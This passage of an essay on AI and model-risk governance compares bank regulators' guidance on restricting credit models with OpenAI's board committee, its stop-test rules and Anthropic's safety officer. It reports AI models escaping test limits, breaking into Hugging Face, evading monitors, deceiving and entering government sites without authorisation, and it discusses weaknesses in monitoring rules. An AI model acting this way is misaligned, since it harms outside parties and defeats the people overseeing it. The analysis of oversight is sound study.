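The regulators wrote that "control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models," meaning the risk staff who make up the second of the three lines. If a review found significant faults, the bank was supposed to bar the model or allow it only under very tight constraints until the faults were fixed, and to reject it if they were too severe to fix. Testing continued after launch, so these powers amounted to a veto before launch and a form of stop authority afterwards. But the regulators did not specify whether a chief executive could lift a restriction. They left the overall framework to the board and senior management,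 so the reviewers' authority still depended on the bank's leaders.

### One credit model, from validation to withdrawal

Suppose a bank builds a machine learning model to predict which car loan applicants will repay. The head of consumer lending owns the model. Its validator works in the risk department under a head of model risk, who reports to the chief risk officer.

The validator tests the model on past loans that the developers had not used. The model predicts a 3% default rate for self-employed borrowers, but 7% of them defaulted. The developers had trained it almost entirely on people with salaries, whose income is steadier.

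| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The validator tests the model's design, data and predictions | The validator, who chooses the tests |
| Finding | The report describes the fault as serious | The validator; the developers can reply but can't change the report |
| Restriction | The model may score only salaried applicants, and staff assess the self-employed by hand | The head of model risk |
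| Exception | The lending team wants to score self-employed applicants during the spring sales season, before the fix is ready. It gets 90 days and a limit of 500 loans | The chief risk officer |
| End of the exception | After 60 days, twice as many self-employed borrowers as expected have missed their first payment | The head of model risk, who stops the exception early |
| Withdrawal | Salaried borrowers now miss payments too, and a retrained version fails its tests. The bank goes back to its old scoring method | The head of model risk, who withdraws approval; the head of lending must stop using the model |

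Internal auditors later check that the model stayed off and that the bank recorded the exception properly.

The job titles and numbers are invented, but the division of work follows the 2011 guidance. The reviewer in the refund company needed the product head's consent to fix a fault, whereas here the head of lending needs the risk department's consent to use the model. The model therefore stays restricted while a disagreement is unresolved.

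This arrangement can most easily fail through exceptions. The Federal Reserve and OCC allowed control staff to grant temporary exceptions to normal validation, but wanted safeguards such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on the model's use. This bank sends the decision one level higher, to an officer who is responsible for risk and has no sales target. If the head of lending could grant exceptions, the restriction would only be advice. Repeatedly renewing an exception would have much the same effect, even if the right person approved it each time. The regulators therefore also wanted every bank to keep an inventory of its models that listed restrictions and exceptions. An auditor could use it to spot an exception that had been renewed several times.

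The fault in this example is also one that a bank has every reason to fix, because it loses money on the bad loans. Had the model wrongly refused self-employed people who would have repaid, the bank would have lost some profit but might never have known, since nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The guidance treated model risk as a risk to the bank, including its reputation, and unfairness to customers came in mainly through the damage it might do there. (Fair lending laws apply separately.)

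### What changed in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), also known as SR 26-2. They kept the term "effective challenge" and still want reviewers with expertise, independence and enough "organizational standing and influence to effect any change", but they removed most of the detail about what reviewers can do.

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
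|---|---|---|
| Power to restrict a model | Control staff should have it | No equivalent sentence |
| Serious faults | Bar the model or tightly constrain it until fixed; reject it if it can't be fixed | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" |
| Use before validation is complete | Control staff may grant temporary exceptions, with safeguards such as deadlines | Acceptable in some circumstances, such as urgent business need, with suitable controls |
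| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing varies with the model |
| Status | What supervisors expect of banks | Not enforceable; ignoring it brings no supervisory criticism |

Under the new version, banks can still let their reviewers restrict models, and those that already do may continue. But a head of model risk who is arguing with a head of lending can no longer cite a regulator's statement that gives her that authority. Ethics staff at technology companies found that a legal requirement was their most effective argument, so losing that support could matter even at a bank that hasn't changed its own policies. The clause on urgent business need may weaken her position further, because it names no one who must approve early use and sets no deadline, and a lending department can nearly always describe a launch as urgent.

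Regulators can still act against a bank that breaks the law, or whose poor management of model risk leads to "unsafe or unsound practices". That threat is strongest when a model endangers the bank itself. The Federal Reserve's 2011 definition of model risk covered the potential for adverse consequences of any kind, but the current one covers only adverse financial consequences, so harm to customers fits even less well than before.

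There are good reasons for the revision to reduce the number of models banks review, but they don't explain why the people who review the important ones should have less explicit authority. A bank that gives every spreadsheet a full review has less time for the models that could make it fail. The new text excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency had already had to tell small community banks that its guidance did not require annual model validation.

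### The AI systems that the guidance leaves out

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI remain covered. The guidance would apply to the car loan model, but not to a chatbot that explains to applicants why the bank refused them or an agent that negotiates repayments with people in arrears.

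The Federal Reserve still expects banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to decide what controls are appropriate for tools the guidance doesn't cover. A bank could therefore require an independent validator for its chatbot and allow the head of model risk to switch it off, but it could also let the chatbot's product team approve its own work without contradicting the guidance.

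The OCC announced in April that the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The regulators had not yet done so in early August, according to *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026), which suggests that banks use existing voluntary frameworks in the meantime, including one for financial services that the US Treasury helped to develop.

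The old methods would need some adapting. A validator can compare a credit model's forecasts with which loans went bad, but a chatbot's answers have no single outcome to compare them with. This difficulty makes the regulators' caution understandable, but it also means that banks get the least official help with such systems, which are the ones least familiar to their reviewers.

### Models that belong to a vendor

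Many banks buy models from vendors. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted these models to meet the same principles as those built in-house, though they accepted that a vendor may keep its code secret. The bank was supposed to get the vendor's test results and a clear account of the model's limits, then check how well the model performed on the bank's own customers. The 2026 version of the guidance is shorter but keeps the main idea.

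If the car loan model came from a vendor, the validator could still find the fault by comparing the model's predictions with the results of the bank's own loans. The head of model risk could restrict the model to salaried applicants, and the bank could perhaps add a safety margin to its scores. But the bank couldn't retrain the model itself. It could only ask the vendor to do so, and a vendor with hundreds of other customers might take months or refuse. The vendor might also update the model without telling anyone, and then the validator's report would describe a model that the bank no longer uses.

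Duffus and May, who work for the compliance company Wolters Kluwer, argue that even the power to take a system offline often lies with the vendor. A bank can usually stop sending applications to an outside scoring service. It has less control if the vendor deals with customers directly, as some debt collection firms do, or if the model is built into software that the bank can't run without. Duffus and May therefore want contracts to give the bank the power to act, a right to see how the model works, and prompt notice of incidents and model changes. They also want vendors to pass on complaints that suggest a problem with the AI.

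A contractual right to stop a model is of little use if the bank has no other way to do the work. Managers will hesitate to switch off a model if they know loan processing will halt too, so Duffus and May recommend a tested fallback, such as manual processing or a simpler set of rules. The 2011 guidance called for a similar plan in case a vendor's model became unavailable. A model can become unavailable quickly, as users of Claude Fable 5 found in June 2026.

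In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 American banking professionals, about 72% named either procedures for shutting down a model or the reporting of AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products, so it has an interest in the result. The 72% combines both answers, so it doesn't show how many people chose shutdown procedures.

### Did banks with stronger risk officers do better in 2008?

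The closest evidence on outcomes comes from studies of chief risk officers, the executives responsible for risk across a bank, during the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The researchers measured these officers' rank, pay and reporting lines, but not whether an officer could block a trade or a model. They looked at profits and share prices rather than harm to customers.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies that together held 78% of the banking system's assets. The *Journal of Finance* published the article in 2013. They gave each bank a yearly score for the strength of its risk management, based on six facts from its public filings:

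- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the person's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

The scores varied considerably even among the largest banks. Just before the crisis, Citigroup scored 0.48, JPMorgan Chase 1.18 and Wells Fargo 1.27. Only 40% of the banks had a risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another.

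The main outcome was "tail risk", a bank's average share price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% from 1995 to 2010. Banks whose score before the crisis was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between banks, had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, and their return on assets was 89% higher relative to the average for those years. The 89% figure is probably so large because average profits were low. Ellul and Yerramilli urge great caution about the size of all the crisis effects.

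Over the full period, a one standard deviation higher score was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method. With a 13% reduction, a bank that would have lost 4.7% on its worst days would have lost about 4.1%. Even that modest improvement would require a larger rise in the score than the average bank achieved between 1994 and 2009.

The results are some evidence against the suspicion that banks appoint risk officers merely to please their supervisors, because an officer without real influence should make no difference to risk. But they don't clearly show that the officer matters more than the board. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's role from the board's for the crisis years, the officer's relative pay was linked mainly to higher profits, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were linked mainly to an experienced and active board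 committee.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) looks more directly at reporting lines. It uses basic data on 372 American banks and details of reporting lines for 85 of the larger ones. Those 85 lost an average of 26% of their share value between July 2007 and December 2008.

After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, they found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had share returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than banks that had no risk officer or whose risk officer reported to neither the board nor the chief executive. Share returns were 28 to 37 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. In the fullest comparison, return on equity over the two years was roughly 10 points higher where the risk officer reported to the board and 17 points lower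 where the officer reported to the chief executive.

These differences are large, but only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks in either group could have produced much of the result.

Giving the risk officer a seat on the executive board made no significant difference to share returns. All six risk officers who reported to the chief executive had such a seat, so in this small group seniority did not make up for a poor reporting line. Banks with a risk committee tended to have worse returns, but returns were better when the committee met often. By the study's estimates, a committee had to meet about six or seven times a year before its bank did better than one without a committee, and the average committee met four times.

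### Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers

Cautious leaders might both avoid dangerous loans and give their risk officer a high rank, so their bank could survive a crisis better than its rivals even if the risk officer did nothing useful. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs that this happens. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did, which seems to reflect a lasting difference in culture.

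To account for lasting differences between banks, the study compared each bank with itself in different years. The link with tail risk remained, and the 13% figure comes from this comparison. A permanently cautious culture can't explain why a bank's risk fell after its own score rose, but a change of attitude could. For example, a new chief executive might sell the riskiest assets and promote the risk officer in the same year.

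To address that problem, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's later score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. This assumes that a bank's rivals may influence how it organises risk management but don't directly affect its own risk years later. The link held in this test too. But banks of similar size often have similar businesses and face similar rules, so the assumption may not hold. In the test covering 2001 to 2010, the prediction was also a little weaker than researchers usually want. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changing attitudes can't be the whole explanation, and believe that strong risk officers and cautious leaders both played a part.

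Aebi and colleagues could do less about the problem. They used reporting lines from 2006, so the crisis can't have caused them. For 75 of the banks, they also controlled for performance in 1998, which should capture some of the lasting differences in culture, and the results hardly changed. But they acknowledge that they had no valid way to rule out other hidden differences between the banks. A board that asks the risk officer to report to it directly probably already worries about risk, and might have kept the bank out of trouble under any reporting line.

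## OpenAI: a board committee that can block releases, and staff who must decide when to stop a test

In the bank example, the head of model risk could both refuse to approve a credit model and withdraw one already in use. At OpenAI, different people hold these powers. A committee of directors can block a model's release, but the employees on call must decide whether to stop a test when a model misbehaves. In June 2026, on-call staff let a test continue after an alert, and two weeks later models being tested got into another company's systems.

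### Who decides what

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides decisions about dangerous models among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments, assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee, which is now part of the nonprofit's board, oversees leadership's decisions.

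The Safety Advisory Group mostly advises, though it also approves the company's accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm. Leadership makes the decisions. The board committee's power is harder to determine from the framework alone, because "oversight" could mean anything from reading a summary to refusing a launch.

The framework sets two levels of danger. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for that level, it must "halt further development".

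These levels cover only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that his job also includes matters such as a chatbot's effect on people's mental health.

### From a joint board with Microsoft to the 2025 agreements

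OpenAI earlier shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main investor, to review major new models before their public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then conceded that it had run small trials with an early version of the model before the board reviewed it.

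The joint board could review only what the two companies brought to it. A company can call a trial with real users a test and postpone the review, even though those users experience it much like a release.

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that year, and in September the company made it an independent body of the board. Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That wording doesn't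 make clear whether the committee could order a delay if the rest of the board disagreed.

The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. In return, OpenAI made 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had criticised the restructuring. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that highly capable AI benefits everyone, and not the shareholders' financial interests. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release.

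Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Under the California agreement, he may attend the company's board meetings and see the information its directors receive about AI safety. He told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. But those powers are more secure than an ordinary internal veto, because OpenAI would now have to explain their removal to two attorneys general.

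OpenAI hasn't published the contract or the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Nor has it explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision, as Not For Private Gain complains. Refusing a launch surely counts, but outsiders can't tell whether the committee must also approve restarting a test that has gone wrong, or who, if anyone, can overrule the committee.

### Two formal requests for delay

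In November 2025 Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In 2026 he testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He also said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that waiting for the answers had delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

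This is better evidence than exists for most oversight roles, since few reviewers have had to describe their use of a veto in court. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. He may have said "requested" out of politeness when he could have given an order, or the committee may have asked and leadership agreed, in which case nobody has yet tested whether the committee could insist.

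The lack of pushback may mean that leadership respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays leadership could easily accept. Ethics staff at other technology companies admitted to limiting their requests in this way. The problem is probably smaller for OpenAI's committee, because directors have much less to fear from management than employees do.

The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. If a model can't launch until the committee finishes its review, a director can delay it by asking another question, without accusing anyone of recklessness.

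### The clearance of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay the release.

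By September 1 OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating. It had also concluded that its safeguards were now good enough for a release, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

By OpenAI's account, staff and leadership made the decision to launch Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, attributes the launch to the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. That passage doesn't mention the board committee, although the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch. The committee may have reviewed Astra and let it through,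 which would count as a decision, but OpenAI didn't present it as one.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is disputed. The framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI halted only some of the work and continued whatever met the new controls. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI should have written those safeguards into the framework before any model became Critical, and that it improvised them instead. OpenAI could answer that listing the controls on August 7 counted as specifying the safeguards, so only work that fell short of them had to stop.

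The critics have the stronger argument about timing. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the framework needed rewriting, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI's answer is more persuasive on substance, because the rule exists to prevent unprotected work on a dangerous model, and the company did pause that work. But the same leaders who wanted to sell the product also set the standard and judged whether Astra met it.

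The evidence about Astra was mixed. OpenAI built a simulation based on the July breach and tested whether models would target systems that were off limits. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when researchers told it to try. Later that month Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, and that it often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. Part-time directors would have to weigh such evidence before using a veto, and before a launch most of it comes from the company that wants to release the model.

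### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. The company acted on concerns its own researchers had raised, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model was also more prone to deception than earlier ones.

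The Associated Press calls this a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company chose not to release the model. Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI gave up on this version but plans to build later ones on the same base model.

Staff supplied the evidence and gave the public explanation. OpenAI didn't name the person or body that made the decision, and none of these reports attributes it to the board committee. Leadership most likely decided on the advice of its safety staff, as the framework provides. If leadership withdraws a model before the committee's final review, the committee has no release to veto. The committee could still have influenced the outcome, since executives who expect a veto have a reason to withdraw the model first.

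OpenAI gave up more than Axon, which paused a drone that wasn't yet on sale. OpenAI made its announcement the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But its main product, GPT-6 Astra, stayed on the market, so OpenAI lost only an upgrade.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but shouldn't have been the one to make it. Every leading developer gains from having the best model on the market, and a company that is cautious may only give a less careful rival an advantage. Jackson wants governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. The board committee addresses only part of this argument. Its members have a duty to the mission, not to shareholders, but they can't stop OpenAI's competitors.

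### Five decisions in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is now on sale. The other, an unreleased internal research model, did most of the damage. Nobody had proposed releasing it, so the committee's power to block releases was of little use.

Three accounts of the incident describe the main human decisions: Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*; Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*; and the report by Not For Private Gain.

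| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw models under test reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | Testing continued |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to a test | They judged that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | The models' activity had crashed an internal server | Staff repaired the server, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
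| July 19–21 | Another internal alert went off, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach | Staff investigated, found on July 20 that OpenAI's own models were responsible, and the company said so publicly the next day |
| Late July and August | OpenAI knew what its models had done | It paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run |

The attack began in earnest on July 8, the day after the restart, and peaked between July 11 and 13. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe.

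OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* puts more weight on the timing, since the company had a warning about six weeks before the attack. The May team did not need to foresee a break-in at another company to report that a test was not properly contained.

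### Did staff lack authority, information or a rule?

The on-call staff seem to have had some say over whether the test stopped, since they considered the question and answered it, but how much say they had is less clear. Axios reports that they "determined" that the test could go on, whereas Not For Private Gain writes that they "advised" it. If they only advised, somebody else could have stopped the test and didn't. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity during such an incident and who may approve a restart, which suggests that not everybody knew this at the time.

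They certainly lacked information. The team that noticed the problem in May didn't understand how much it mattered. OpenAI has software that checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests, and the researchers in charge of them got no warning from the company's monitoring. In its technical report, OpenAI estimates that its current software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

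Missing information explains the lack of action in May better than it explains what happened in June. By June 27 the on-call staff had an alert and had traced it to the right test. Not For Private Gain quotes their conclusion that stopping "was not required". A more cautious company would have asked whether continuing the test was justified, rather than whether stopping it was required. OpenAI began writing detailed rules on which behaviour must trigger which response only after the breach, so in June the staff had to rely on their own judgement, and the test kept running by default.

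In the staff's defence, a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert from one is less surprising than the same alert from the payroll system. One employee later admitted that related incidents "have been happening for a while", and people may come to see them as normal. Every false alarm that stops a test also wastes expensive computing time and annoys the researchers waiting for the results.

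But a wrongly stopped test can start again the next day, while a break-in at another company can't be undone. That is a good reason to stop tests early and often, and to set the stopping rule in advance, before anyone is tired or under pressure to finish.

The July restart is the hardest decision to excuse. By then people at OpenAI had seen the models escape their limits in May, received an alert in June and watched a server crash in July. It isn't public who approved the restart or whether that person knew about all three. If they did, they judged badly; if not, the company had left each warning with the people who first received it.

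Outside scrutiny of these decisions is limited. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the period from July 7 to July 13. That period begins on the day of the restart, so their review leaves out the choices made in May and June. The public depends on OpenAI's own report for those choices, and the company had reason to word it carefully because one state attorney general was demanding documents and others were telling it to preserve them.

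Deciding whether to release a model and deciding whether to stop a test call for different arrangements. Before a release, the committee can spend days or weeks reviewing a finished model and its test results while the model stays off the market. During a test, the model is already running, the evidence is incomplete, and the model can do harm while people discuss what to do. Four directors with other jobs can't make the decisions during a test, but they could insist that the company have rules for making them and tell the committee about every serious alert. OpenAI hasn't revealed whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June.

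European law has a similar gap, as The Next Web points out, because its duty to report serious incidents applies only once a developer has put a model on the market.

### New rules for stopping a test

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI suspended research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. The company insisted that the new safeguards were not simply a reaction to the breach.

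OpenAI then changed the rule for its staff. Monitoring software now has to cover all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools. If the software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and they can end the experiment immediately. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert was false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

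This reverses the default of June 27. The staff on call that day had traced the alert to real activity, so they didn't think it was a false alarm, but they thought the activity wasn't serious enough to stop. Under the new rule, that is no longer a reason to continue if the software gives the alert its highest rating.

The test then stays off while the teams investigate, much as the bank's credit model stayed restricted during a dispute. OpenAI aims to send the alert within half an hour of detecting a problem, so a pause could take up to an hour, whereas the attack on Hugging Face ran for days.

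The rule has some weak points. Its wording, "expected to", is softer than "must". The research team, which wants its results, helps judge whether the alert is false. The rule depends on software detecting the problem, and OpenAI's own tests show that Astra can sometimes evade such software when researchers instruct it to. A person's observation, such as the one in May, doesn't start the 30-minute clock. OpenAI plans a separate procedure for concerns that employees raise, with a set response for each level of severity.

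In August, OpenAI said several of these measures were unfinished. It was still building a tool to shut down tests across the whole company, and another to end a test automatically if nobody answered the alert. With the second tool, a test could stop without an employee having to make that difficult decision in the middle of the night. OpenAI had also not yet decided who may approve a restart, the decision that went most badly wrong in July.

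OpenAI estimates that monitoring under the new safeguards adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. A company that devotes that much computing power to alerts has presumably decided to take them seriously, but it will also be tempted to monitor less to save money once public attention fades.

OpenAI also introduced a check, similar to the release check, before models are used internally. Astra models had to pass a set of behaviour tests, which OpenAI calls "blocking", before its own staff could use them. The company then restricted their use for an initial period before making them more widely available as coding assistants. This check might help with research models that never reach the committee, if OpenAI applies it to them as well.

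OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 but paused the training of its most advanced models again in the second half of September. By then it had disclosed further cases in which its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. The company presented all these pauses as its own decisions and did not credit the board committee. The pauses show that OpenAI is willing to stop work even when doing so sets it back. They are weaker evidence that staff on call would stop a test, because halting work is a much easier choice for executives after a public scandal than for an employee who has one ambiguous alert before any scandal.

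### Part-time directors, shared boards and missing staff

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. All its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them supervise the company, though it had hired people to give away money. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Without staff, the committee depends on management for information more than most board committees do.

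The critics also object to the overlap between the two boards. When they wrote, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company it is supposed to control. OpenAI had recently added two more people to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies are prominent OpenAI customers. Directors who sit on both boards have to judge whether a company they help to steer has been careful enough. The 2025 agreements require at least one more director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and gave OpenAI a year to find one.

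Another complaint concerns which rules are legally enforceable. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union. California can penalise the company for breaking it. Not For Private Gain considers it a diluted version of the Preparedness Framework because it leaves out the promise to stop developing a Critical model. OpenAI (2026) replies that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. Both claims can be true, because the promise to halt development still stands but is voluntary. OpenAI can rewrite that promise and has begun to do so.

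OpenAI describes the committee more favourably, as independent oversight at board level, and says that the committee and the Safety Advisory Group have reviewed the response to the July incident. Kolter's testimony best supports this view, since a committee that existed only for show would be unlikely to delay releases repeatedly. But a committee can be effective at the end of the process, when the company has to bring releases to it, and still know little about what happens earlier.

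In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation addressed one of the objections by appointing Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded a nonprofit research centre on the subject. He will observe the company's board meetings but has no vote, so he seems to be the second nonprofit-only director that the agreements require, appointed more than a month before the deadline.

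His appointment also gives the committee a second specialist who can question the company's safety tests in detail. It does less to ease the shortage of time and staff, because Christiano too has another job. He remains a senior technical adviser at the US government centre that evaluates AI models, where he will have to stand aside from anything involving OpenAI.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and urged the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee does not yet fully meet that standard, because the dates, reasons and subjects of its two formal delays remain secret.

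A committee with few or no staff of its own also depends on employees to speak frankly. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, two of whom had helped investigate the July incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny having leaked to the press and maintain that they dealt with outside researchers within the company's norms at the time. They say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

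The letter gives only their side, and people who have just lost their jobs aren't neutral about the reasons. But the fear they describe could do damage even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss them. An employee who sees something odd in a test, as the team did in May, has to decide whether to raise it, and raising it is harder when colleagues have just been fired for unclear reasons. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to state publicly that staff may raise concerns inside and outside OpenAI, and to write down how they may work with independent safety organisations.

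## Anthropic: a safety officer who decides jointly with the chief executive

OpenAI leaves the final decision on a release to a committee of directors, while Anthropic gives the comparable decision to two of its executives. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the company's assessment of its catastrophic risks and any model development or release plans that depend on that assessment. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met one of its warning thresholds, but the policy they administer did not require anyone to stop.

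### The officer's duties and interests

The duties come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. As of November 12, the newest entry on the company's policy page was still a risk report from August, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophes, such as biological attacks or an AI system that sabotages the training of its successors, so it would not apply to a model that wrongly refused refunds.

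The officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", reviews major contracts, receives reports of violations and makes sure the safety work gets enough resources. He also proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it. That last power matters a good deal because the policy relies on terms such as "significantly more capable" and "strong argument".

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024. He apparently kept it when Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz listed the chief science officer among those who can veto big advances.

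Amodei reportedly owns about 2% of Anthropic and has said that the seven co-founders hold roughly equal shares, so Kaplan's stake is probably worth billions of dollars. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and 2% of that alone would be $2.6 billion. Anthropic bars the outside reviewers of its risk reports from having any financial interest in the company but has no such rule for the officer.

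Few of the oversight roles in Frimpong and Botchey's survey ranked this high. Kaplan has the competence and influence that American bank regulators wanted in a reviewer, since he understands the models and a chief executive can't easily ignore a co-founder. His incentives are more doubtful, because a chief scientist wants the research to succeed, and here he also judges whether it has become too dangerous. The policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer, sets his pay or can dismiss him. Meta's chief privacy officer for product, by contrast, has formal protection against dismissal.

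### How a risk report gets approved

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all publicly available models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The company's experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.

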